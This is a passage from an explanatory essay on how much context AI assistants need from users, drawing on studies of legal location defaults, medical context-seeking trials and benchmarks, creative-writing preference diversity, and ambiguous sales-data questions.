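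When told to give a single answer, the models assumed the United States in 74.5% of their responses to English prompts and China in 53.3% of their responses to Chinese prompts. Without added instructions, the shares were about 24% and 51%. In English, the models then gave many more general answers or comparisons of several countries.

The language of the prompt influenced the answer more than the model's origin did. All seven models referred to China more often in Chinese and to the United States more often in English. Without added instructions, the American models assumed American institutions in 29.2% of their English responses but only 0.8% of their Chinese ones.

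This default suits a Mandarin speaker in Shanghai but not one who rents a flat in Toronto. The second person therefore has a higher specification need, even if both send the same words. Wang and Suresh used brief topic headings rather than real requests, which may mention a city, a currency or a local agency, so their percentages don't show how often this happens to actual users.

An assistant can reduce the risk by stating its assumption. Escher and colleagues quote a reply from GPT-5.5 Pro to someone who had shouted "I resign" and walked out of work. It began, "Assuming you're in California", which at least lets someone in Texas notice the problem. They also tested 23 models on legal problems with and without the user's location. When they included it, 21 models were more likely to apply the law to the user's own situation, with a median increase of 4.4 percentage points. Even with the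 location, an assistant may lack other facts it needs.

### How courts fill gaps in contracts

No contract covers everything, so courts have long had to decide what to do about missing information. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner compare two ways to choose a default rule, which supplies a term when the parties haven't agreed on one. Courts can choose the term most parties would have wanted, which saves them from writing it down. Or they can choose what Ayres and Gertner call a penalty default, a term that at least one party would dislike, to give that party a reason to speak up.

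American sales law has examples of both. When a contract leaves out the price, courts can supply a reasonable one, which is a default of the first kind, but if it leaves out the quantity, they generally won't enforce it. The default quantity is effectively zero, which hardly any buyer and seller would want. Ayres and Gertner explain the difference by who can fill the gap most easily. A court can find out the market price afterwards, but the parties can state the quantity much more easily than a court can reconstruct it.

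A penalty default can also push one party to disclose information it would rather keep quiet. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers making a replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, which the carrier could not have foreseen. Under this rule, a customer who wants protection against unusually large losses has to tell the carrier about them in advance. The carrier can then take more care or charge more. Without the rule, the customer might stay silent to avoid the higher price.

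The same reasoning suggests which gaps in the deposit request an assistant might fill itself. It can assume that the tenant rents an ordinary home from a private landlord, if most people who ask do, and it can look up the deadline for the list of deductions. The location is more like the quantity in a sales contract, because the tenant can state it in a word and the assistant may have no reliable way to work it out. The assistant could therefore wait for the tenant to say where the home is before giving a verdict.

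The analogy fails in an important respect, because a court's default settles what the contract means. If the court supplies a reasonable price, the buyer owes that price. An assistant's default is only a guess about something that is already true or false. If it assumes that the landlord registered the deposit when the landlord didn't, a tenant who relies on that assumption may give up money they could have recovered.

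A penalty default also depends on people knowing what they need to disclose. A mill owner knows how much each idle day costs and can learn that a carrier won't pay for losses it hasn't heard about. The tenant has the facts about the deposit but doesn't know which ones matter. The assistant may know that, but it needs the tenant to supply the facts. The tenant usually isn't withholding them to gain an advantage either, so a bare refusal to answer would penalise the tenant without explaining what to add.

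### What the tenant still has to say

Under the made-up deposit rule, law and convention deal with some of the gaps in the tenant's request and leave others open.

| What the request leaves unsaid | What law or convention provides | What the tenant has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| How to organise the answer | A standard form of legal analysis | Nothing |
| The deadline for the list of deductions | A fixed number of days | Where the home is |
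| Whether the landlord met the deadline | A rule that makes the date decisive | When the list arrived, if it did |
| Whether there was damage | A distinction between damage and ordinary wear | The condition of the home and the landlord's reason |
| Whether the landlord registered the deposit | A rule that makes registration decisive | The registration details, or the result of a check |

Yao and colleagues' system follows a similar division. It first asks users to select their location, then asks multiple-choice questions about other missing facts. In a blind comparison, 100 users rated its accuracy at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4o. These ratings are users' impressions, not a lawyer's assessment, so they are better evidence that people liked the questions than that the advice was right.

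Multiple-choice questions would help the tenant because they replace legal categories with things the tenant can recognise. To answer "Was there damage beyond ordinary wear?", the tenant has to make the legal judgment they came for help with, whereas they can answer "Did the landlord mention a stain, a broken fitting or something else?" just by reporting what happened. If the tenant doesn't know whether the landlord registered the deposit, the assistant should explain how to check before it gives a verdict.

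## Medicine: when the answer depends on facts about one person

Nobody can safely answer "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" without knowing more about the person asking. Medicine has at least as many shared practices as law, and many medical answers are plainly right or wrong. Clinical guidelines set out who should receive which treatment, and the leaflet in a packet of ibuprofen lists who should not take it, but both depend on facts that the question leaves out. Checking also helps less than it does in coding, because proof of a wrong answer may come only after the harm.

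### Case facts and the harm of a wrong guess

Three questions about the same drug need very different amounts of context:

- "How does ibuprofen relieve pain?" It blocks enzymes that make prostaglandins, chemicals that cause inflammation and make nerves more sensitive. This is true whoever asks, so the user has nothing to add.
- "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" The answer depends on the person's illnesses, their other medicines and the cause of the pain.
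- "Can a 45-year-old man with a strained back, healthy kidneys, no history of ulcers and no other medicines take ibuprofen for five days?" A clinician who asks this has already supplied most of what the answer depends on.

All three questions require much the same medical knowledge. The personal question needs more context from the user only because its answer depends on facts about the person. The clinician's answer depends on those facts too, but clinicians learn in training which ones to collect, whereas patients, like people without legal training, often don't know what to mention.

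The harm a wrong guess could do is a separate factor. "What size of knee support should I buy?" depends on a measurement that only the user can take, but the worst likely result of a wrong guess is having to return the support. "Should someone who has swallowed bleach make themselves vomit?" is far more serious, yet the answer is no for everybody, because the bleach would burn the throat again coming back up.

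| | Same answer for everyone | Answer depends on the person |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer does little harm | How does ibuprofen relieve pain? | What size of knee support should I buy? |
| A wrong answer can do serious harm | Should someone who has swallowed bleach make themselves vomit? | Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain? |

An assistant needs context when the answer depends on facts about the person, and the more harm a wrong answer could do, the less the assistant can rely on a default instead. Suppose a default is right for 95 people in 100. If it is a size of knee support, the other five return a parcel, and many buyers would accept that risk to avoid looking for a tape measure. But if an assistant assumes that people asking about ibuprofen don't take blood thinners, the other five risk serious bleeding, which is why asking was worthwhile in the earlier ibuprofen calculation.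 Many everyday medical questions both depend on personal facts and carry a risk of serious harm, so patients have to state things that an assistant could reasonably assume elsewhere.

Doctors get most of these facts by talking to the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. In 66 cases, this first diagnosis matched the one they finally accepted. In the other 14, an examination or test presumably revealed something the patient could not have reported.

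### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people have to choose which facts to give a model. They published their plan for the trial before collecting data, and recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a person with a persistent headache, then chose the care that person needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

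The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. For comparison, the researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and had language models play the part of the users.

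| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care.

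Users did not always give the model all the information it needed. In conversations with real users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected transcripts, and in 16 of them the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The participants had the whole scenario in front of them but still left facts out, in one case deliberately, to test the model's suggestions. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply.

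Missing information explains only part of the poor results. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Users also failed to make good use of correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if users had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A model with more facts might have offered a shorter and better list, so the two problems probably overlap.

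The simulated users did much better than the real ones, and their scores for naming medical conditions were unrelated to real users' scores on the same scenarios. This is a reason to be cautious about the many studies of clarifying questions that use a language model as the user.

The trial's models date from 2024, when the researchers collected their data. Current models have more medical knowledge and may ask more questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether real users would benefit. Other trials are often hard to use as an update because many don't specify which model version they tested. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found this omission in half of the 58 randomised trials it counted in the literature from 2023 to 2026.

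### Whether newer models ask for the decisive fact

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran a much smaller test on recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a short, misspelled message and reveals the danger only later. In one case, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, but also has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. Skipping insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

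In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. When another patient wrote that their leg was sore and they had "maybe pulled it", all three suggested treatments for a muscle strain, including ibuprofen. That patient had a swollen calf after a long journey and took hormonal contraception, so they might have had a blood clot. The models were more careful when the opening message contained something alarming, such as "chest hurt".

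Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to start with the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case was. None of the 12 first replies now gave home-care advice too early, but the models still didn't reliably ask about the fact that mattered. In a version with a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only in reply to questions, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. Every model recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so they had lacked a fact about the patient rather than medical knowledge.

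A 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". The researchers meant alcohol, but one model took him to mean water and told him small sips were a good idea.

These results come from four cases, with one run for each combination of model and instruction, so they illustrate a failure but don't show how common it is. The design of a test can also change the apparent failure rate. Hua and colleagues describe an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department in more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated that work with five other models. Those models judged urgency correctly in 63.6% of cases with an exam-style format and in 70.1% when they received messages written in a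 patient's style and could reply freely.

### MediQ and the problem of lucky guesses

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attempt to measure whether models seek missing facts, turned multiple-choice medical exam questions into conversations. The model began with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could either answer the exam question or ask about the patient. A second model answered its questions from the rest of the patient's record.

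The models of the time seldom asked questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55.8% of one set of cases correctly when it had the full record and 45.6% when it had only the opening. When it had the opening and could ask questions, its accuracy fell to 42.2%, partly because it asked repetitive questions or ones the record couldn't answer. The best version of the system rated its own confidence and explained its reasoning before deciding whether to ask. It closed about half of the accuracy gap between having only the opening and having the full record.

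With no information about the patient, GPT-3.5 was right 36.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. The options must therefore have contained clues to the answer. The newer model described earlier, which usually chose correctly from incomplete openings, was also answering MediQ cases. Huang and colleagues concluded that a model's final accuracy overstates its ability to seek information.

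A patient's missing facts can matter even when the assistant guesses correctly without them. Suppose that 100 people send the ibuprofen request and 95 of them can safely take it. An assistant that says yes to everyone will be right 95% of the time without asking a question. But if all 100 messages are the same, nobody can tell beforehand which five people are at risk, so everyone needs to supply the missing facts. The assistant would score 95% on a test that counts correct answers, even though it did nothing to find the people it could harm.

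Huang and colleagues dealt with this in their own medical tasks by giving several cases the same opening but different answers, so a model that always guesses the most common answer fails the other cases. They also tested the order in which models asked for facts, because an early finding in a diagnosis can determine which later ones matter. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually gathered all the facts they needed.

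Well-chosen follow-up questions can recover much of the accuracy lost when patient information is missing. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that chooses questions by how much they should reduce its uncertainty about the diagnosis. On 129 MediQ cases, accuracy was 50.4% with complete information and 26.0% with parts of the record hidden. Follow-up questions raised it to 46.1%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. Questions chosen by a simpler method raised it to 41.2%.

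### How HealthBench grades requests for context

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) replaced exam questions with 5,000 realistic health conversations and rubrics written by doctors. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, where a good reply has to recognise that important details are missing and ask for them (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*).

Each criterion in a rubric is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grader adds the points for every criterion that the reply meets and divides the total by the sum of the positive points:

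Score = points for the criteria met ÷ all available positive points.

A made-up rubric for the ibuprofen request awards 8 points for asking about blood thinners and 5 for explaining which symptoms need urgent care, and deducts 7 for recommending a dose without conditions. A reply that asks about blood thinners but doesn't mention urgent symptoms gets 8 of 13 possible points, or 62%. One that explains the urgent symptoms but recommends a dose unconditionally gets 5 − 7 = −2 points, which counts as 0 because negative totals are raised to 0.

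The grader is a language model, GPT-4.1, which agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the leading models' average scores had doubled within a year, but context-seeking was still unreliable in the original results.

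Scores from 2026 give only indirect evidence about this skill. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench questions to test the AI Overviews in Google's search results. The Overviews earned 35.2% of the available points on 495 context-seeking questions and 62.0% on questions about emergencies. These scores cover only accuracy and completeness, so they don't measure whether the answers asked for missing facts. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives length-adjusted scores of 41.2 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from all of HealthBench's themes.

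OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in doctors' judgment, GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek necessary context less often than both older models and doctors who replied to the same conversations. The company doesn't give the rates, and it was testing its own product. The doctors who replied also had to do so in writing, whereas in a clinic they could have questioned the patient directly.

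A successor, *HealthBench Professional*, tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as advice on a patient's care, medical writing and research. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 59.1 and Claude Opus 5 scores 57.8, again after adjustment for length. Clinicians know which facts matter and can include them, so these requests are more like the clinician's question about ibuprofen than the patient's. High scores would be weak evidence that a model can help people who don't know what to mention.

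### Urgent advice and conditional answers

Asking for every fact that might matter would also cause harm. Someone with crushing chest pain shouldn't have to give a medical history before an assistant tells them to call an ambulance. In one HealthBench conversation, a clinician asks for help with a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment for a bleeding joint. Under the rubric, a reply earns 10 points if its first sentence or two tell the clinician to call for help, and loses 10 if it never does. In another conversation, about a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen level is dropping, replies earn points for not asking for unnecessary context.

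People may be willing to wait for an answer when their case is less urgent. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 163 people asked language models about their own health. Participants valued being asked for details, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. Google Research conducted the studies and used the findings to design an assistant that asks for context, so independent confirmation would be useful.

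An assistant can also avoid the delay by giving a conditional answer, which states what to do in each case that matters. For the person with back pain, it might be: "Yes, for a few days at the dose on the packet, unless you take a blood thinner, have kidney disease or have ever had a stomach ulcer. If any of these applies, ask a pharmacist first." (A real answer would need a few more exceptions.) This gives most people the advice they need straight away and tells the others which fact changes it. Users still have to apply the missing context, but they don't have to share it with the assistant. In one HealthBench example, a response can earn 5 points for suitable caution or a conditional answer when a user demands the cause of a headache but refuses to say more.

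A conditional answer works only if people recognise that a condition applies to them. Someone who takes apixaban may not know that it is a blood thinner, so it is safer to name the common blood thinners. The patient who skipped an insulin injection called the illness a "sugar problem". In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people were poor at choosing between the possibilities a model offered, and readers would face a similar task with a long list of exceptions.

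It also matters where in a reply a warning appears. Hua and colleagues sent the message about vomiting to ChatGPT in July 2026. ChatGPT recommended sips of fluid and bland food, then listed seven reasons to seek urgent care. The last of the seven included "significant underlying medical conditions", and ChatGPT asked about them only after the list. The phrase technically includes diabetes, but it doesn't mention insulin, and a sick person might have stopped reading long before reaching it.

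Covering more possibilities also makes an answer longer. The length adjustment for HealthBench Hard deducts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a reply that lists every rare exception could lose more points than it gains. When many facts matter, or when the importance of one depends on another, a few questions will usually be easier for the patient than a page of conditions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds a third option for clinical models, leaving the decision to someone else. For example, if the person with back pain doesn't know what their tablets are for, the assistant can tell them to show the packet to a pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen.

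## Creative writing: how widely acceptable answers vary

Many different wedding speeches could be good, and there is no test to run or legal list of required facts to narrow the choice. A wide range of acceptable answers may be another reason some requests need so much context, because the user has to say more to lead the assistant to the right one. Limericks don't fit this explanation well. Thousands of different limericks would be acceptable, yet most people who type "write me a limerick" have nothing to add.

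### Two meanings of a wide range

A request can have many acceptable answers because one user would accept many, or because different users would accept different ones. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each ask for a limerick and, separately, a speech for a sister's wedding, and the assistant has four drafts of each. The limericks are about a cat, a baker, a bishop and a robot. One speech teases the bride, one is tender, one is a brief toast and one rhymes. The table lists the drafts each user would accept in this made-up example.

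| User | Limericks the user would accept | Speeches the user would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cat, baker, bishop, robot | Teasing |
| Ben | Cat, baker, bishop, robot | Tender |
| Chloe | Cat, baker, robot | Brief, rhyming |

Every limerick and every speech suits somebody, so both ranges look equally wide when the three users are pooled. But the assistant can send everyone the cat limerick without knowing anything about them, while no speech suits more than one person. The most that a single default can achieve is

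best default = max over x of (users who would accept x ÷ all users),

where x is a draft. That is 3/3 for the limericks and 1/3 for the speeches.

The assistant tends to need less context when each user accepts more drafts. If Ben also liked the teasing speech, the best default would suit two of the three users. Narrow tastes don't increase the need for context if users share them. If all three accepted only the tender speech, the assistant could send it to everyone. The need for context therefore depends on how much the drafts each user accepts overlap, and the total number of good answers is a poor guide to it.

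Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, similarly argues that in conversation an assistant should give different users different replies, but keep its replies to any one user consistent with that person's preferences.

The type of text doesn't determine which meaning applies. A limerick for a colleague's retirement party has to name the colleague and joke about something the office will recognise, so it needs almost as much context as the speech. But someone who wants a sample wedding speech for an English class could use any of the four speeches.

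### How far readers disagree

The speech in the table needs context only because the three users have different tastes, and real readers often disagree about creative text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed people pairs of short excerpts in the style of a famous author and asked them to choose one from each pair. A trained writer wrote one excerpt and an AI model wrote the other, and the readers didn't know which was which. Twenty-eight of the readers had trained in creative writing at leading American universities, and 516 were general readers with a college education.

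When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the AI's writing in roughly a quarter of comparisons, and the general readers did in somewhat more than half. Readers within each group also disagreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement about writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

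The researchers then trained a model further on each author's complete works. Both groups now preferred the AI's excerpts on average, but agreement among the general readers was still only 0.12. A group's average preference is therefore a poor guide to which of two texts a particular member will choose.

Low agreement can also mean that readers chose carelessly or had no real preference. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) offer some evidence that differences in taste are part of the explanation. They measured 17 features, such as sentence length and how much the mood varied, in 1,471 stories rated by 101 people, then built a statistical model of each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed and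 how the emotion shifted. But the experts and non-experts had mostly rated different collections of stories, so some of the difference may come from the stories.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) reports a similar divide over very short Spanish fiction. Occasional readers focused on entertainment and emotional impact, whereas experts were more likely to notice depth of theme and references to other works.

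People also often disagree about answers to the everyday requests sent to chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and they often split over which was better.

These studies probably overstate how much users need to say, because they mostly measure which text a reader prefers. Ben may prefer the tender speech and still be willing to give the teasing one. Users need to explain a preference only when the other drafts would be unacceptable, or so much worse that explaining is worth the effort.

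### Recognising a draft one could not describe

Tastes differ, and many users can't state theirs until they have seen a draft. Research on problem-solving suggests why. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) discussed problems that lack a clear goal or a clear set of steps. According to Liu's (1996) summary of Simon's description, such problems have no definite test for a solution, no clear boundary around the relevant information and no fixed set of permitted moves. A wedding speech lacks all three of these features, which a sudoku has.

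The psychologist Walter Reitman had earlier used the example of composing a fugue, a piece of music in which several parts take up the same tune in turn. The instruction "write a fugue" specifies the form and little else. Reitman called the unspecified requirements "open constraints", which the composer fills in while writing. Once the composer has chosen a tune, finding a second part that fits it is a much more definite task. Pirolli (1992), in *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, cites both Reitman and Simon in describing design as work that includes finding and reformulating the goals.

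Simon argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He thought a problem will seem ill structured to anyone who has to work through it step by step while drawing on a very large memory of things that might be relevant. That fits the person preparing the speech, who knows thousands of things about their sister but can't go through them all before typing a request. When a draft calls her Lizzie, they remember at once that she hates the name.

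A composer settles a fugue's open constraints by their own taste, but an assistant writing the speech settles them for someone else. It has to choose a tone, a length and an opening to produce any draft, and the sibling may not realise that these were choices.

Showing several drafts can replace some of the description the user would otherwise have to provide, and it works faster when the user would accept more of the possible answers. Suppose a speech can vary in six ways, such as tone and length, with three options for each. That makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If only one is right and all are equally likely, identifying it takes log₂ 729, or about 9.5 bits of information. A choice between four drafts supplies at most two bits, so the user would need at least five rounds. But if the user cares only about tone and length, there are nine combinations to tell apart, which takes about 3.2 bits,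 or two rounds with well-chosen drafts.

Offering several drafts works only if they differ in ways the user cares about. If Ana chose among four tender speeches that differed only in their adjectives, the assistant would learn almost nothing about whether she wants to tease her sister.

### When two answers are meaningfully different

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into eight categories by what makes two answers meaningfully different to a user. Two solutions to a mathematics problem should reach the same result but may use different methods, whereas two stories should differ in more than vocabulary. The last column of the table shows how often people agreed on whether two answers were meaningfully different.

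| Kind of task | Example | What counts as a different answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing; answers should match | 99% |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Another correct answer | 99% |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | Another random result | 87% |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method | Not tested |
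| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy. | Another strategy | 92% |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective | 85% |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone | 74% |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view | 92% |

To test the categories, 22 people labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half the people used their own judgement, and the other half saw the definition for the relevant category. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the definitions mostly agree with people's own judgement. The study left out mathematics because the participants weren't proficient enough.

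Agreement was lowest for creative writing, at 74%. People choosing between the two labels at random would agree about half the time, so 74% still leaves considerable doubt. Readers may therefore disagree not only about which speech is better but also about whether the assistant has offered them a real choice. However, each category had only 15 pairs, from five requests.

The categories also show why the number of acceptable answers doesn't predict how much context a user needs to give. About 20 countries would be a correct answer to "Name one Spanish-speaking country", and the request needs no more detail because any of them will do. Jain and colleagues call such tasks underspecified, but the request doesn't omit anything that a good answer depends on. A good Mother's Day gift, by contrast, depends on the mother. A riddle needs no context and a wedding speech needs a lot, yet both count as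 creative writing. An assistant can use the classification to decide how its drafts should differ, but not to tell whether the user will mind which one they get.

Jain and colleagues used the categories to get more varied answers from five models. Each model first classifies the task, then receives an instruction suited to that type. For creative writing, the instruction asks for several responses that vary elements such as tone, genre, point of view and structure. On open-ended tasks, this produced more meaningfully different answers than asking for "different" or "diverse" ones. On questions with one correct answer, general requests for variety produced about two different answers on average, at least one of which must have been wrong. With the tailored instruction, the three commercial models consistently gave one answer.

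Graders using a checklist written for each request found that the quality of the answers hardly fell. The researchers didn't test whether users found a draft they liked among the alternatives, which is what matters if the drafts are to replace a description from the user.

### How a typical draft hides the choice

Most assistants return one draft unless the user asks for more, and that draft is often much like the ones other users get. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They used a program to represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a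 social media page about success and wealth.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that these scores overstate repetition, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even if their ideas differ. Answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for this effect.

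The critics also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect a common human habit. Neither team had a reliable set of human answers to test this against.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories by members of an online writing forum, all written from the same 44 forum prompts. Human judges read a story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When a model had written the first story, the judges chose one by a different model over one by a person 91% of the time. This figure comes from only 28 sets of stories, but a larger automated comparison gave much the same result. Stories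 by models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 resembled individual human stories fairly well, but varied much less as a group than the human stories did.

Different models' answers may be becoming more similar. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the task was to list unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, where 0 is the same meaning. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers call their analysis preliminary, and each model answered each request only once.

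As with code, a shared default does no harm to users who like it. Other users can't tell from a single draft that there was a choice. If Ben gets a teasing speech, he may conclude that wedding speeches are supposed to be teasing, or that the assistant can't write tender ones. Asking again may not help, since the next draft is likely to be similar.

Training may partly explain why the answers are so similar. Developers often train assistants using reward models, which are programs that score answers. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched average human ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer or liked several answers about equally. If a reward model scores one of two equally popular speeches higher, training will push the assistant towards that one. The researchers didn't establish how much of the similarity this explains.

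In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 responses gave the user several metaphors to choose from, and most of these responses came from five models. Of the 37 different comparisons in all the responses, 26 appeared only in these lists. The models could therefore produce less common comparisons, but seldom did so when they gave only one.

### Adding constraints after the first draft

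Perhaps users don't need to explain their tastes at the start, because they can correct a draft quickly. A three-minute speech has about 400 words and takes under two minutes to read, and the sibling can type "less sentimental, and don't call her Lizzie" in a few seconds. The first request could be a single line, and the user would mention only the preferences that the draft got wrong. This is how the assistant in the study by Kim and colleagues helped people who hadn't worked out what they wanted.

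How hard a response is to correct depends on what has to change. A user can easily ask for a different length or tone, but one who finds the whole idea of a speech dull may not know what to ask for instead. Schaeffer and colleagues tested short additions to their requests, such as an instruction to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most effective additions cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. D K and Hatzel showed the models the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled human ones. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that specific briefs made individual ideas more novel, while the models' ideas remained similar to one another overall.

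These results are less discouraging for someone who needs only one speech. Ana needs a speech that suits her family, and a few corrections may be enough for that even if the assistant's range is narrow. Her speech can resemble those that thousands of strangers receive, unless her guests have recently heard a similar one. None of these experiments followed a user from first draft to finished text, so they don't show how many corrections people usually need.

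Revision also can't supply facts that the assistant never had. Suppose the best story about the bride is that she built a raft out of the neighbours' fence when she was nine. No draft will include it unless her sibling mentions it. Without it, the assistant may invent a childhood memory that the guests would recognise as false, or fall back on remarks that would fit any bride. It could instead leave a marked space in the first draft for a story about the bride and her sibling as children. The sibling can then see what kind of story would fit and where it would go, and may remember the raft sooner than if asked a general question about the bride.

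## Data analysis and research: hidden choices inside the question

The question "Did the price change hurt sales?" leaves out information an analyst needs, but this is harder to notice than a missing description of the couple in a request for a wedding speech, because the shop's records seem to contain a yes or no answer. The analyst has to choose what counts as sales, which weeks or months to include, what to compare them with and how large an error the owner can tolerate. Each choice can change the answer, yet the reported result will look like a plain fact about the shop.

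### Opposite answers from the same records

Suppose the shop raised its price from $10 to $12 on 1 September, while a similar shop nearby kept its price the same. The table gives the number of items each one sold.

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, last year | 900 | 800 |
| The shop, this year | 1,000 | 900 |
| The nearby shop, this year | 500 | 520 |

The shop sold 100 fewer items in September than in August, but sales might have fallen without the price rise. The analyst needs to estimate what the shop would have sold at the old price. If sales had followed last year's pattern, they would have fallen by a ninth, to 1,000 × 800/900 = 889. The shop sold 900, so the price rise did no visible harm. If sales had instead grown by 4%, as they did at the nearby shop, they would have reached 1,000 × 520/500 = 1,040. By that estimate, the price rise reduced sales by 140.

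Both estimates are defensible. Last year's figures allow for the usual end of the summer trade, and the nearby shop's figures allow for whatever was different about this September. The meaning of "sales" matters as well:

| Meaning of "sales" | Basis for the estimate | Expected at the old price | Actual | Did the price rise hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items sold | Last year's pattern | 889 | 900 | No |
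| Items sold | The nearby shop | 1,040 | 900 | Yes |
| Revenue | Last year's pattern | $8,890 | $10,800 | No |
| Revenue | The nearby shop | $10,400 | $10,800 | No |

The choice of period can reverse the table's one "yes". Suppose the owner put up a notice about the new price in August, and customers bought 100 items early to avoid it. If the analyst moves those sales to September, the figures become 900 for August and 1,000 for September. At the nearby shop's growth rate, September sales would have been only 936, so the price rise no longer seems to have hurt. The owner may be the only person who remembers the notice.

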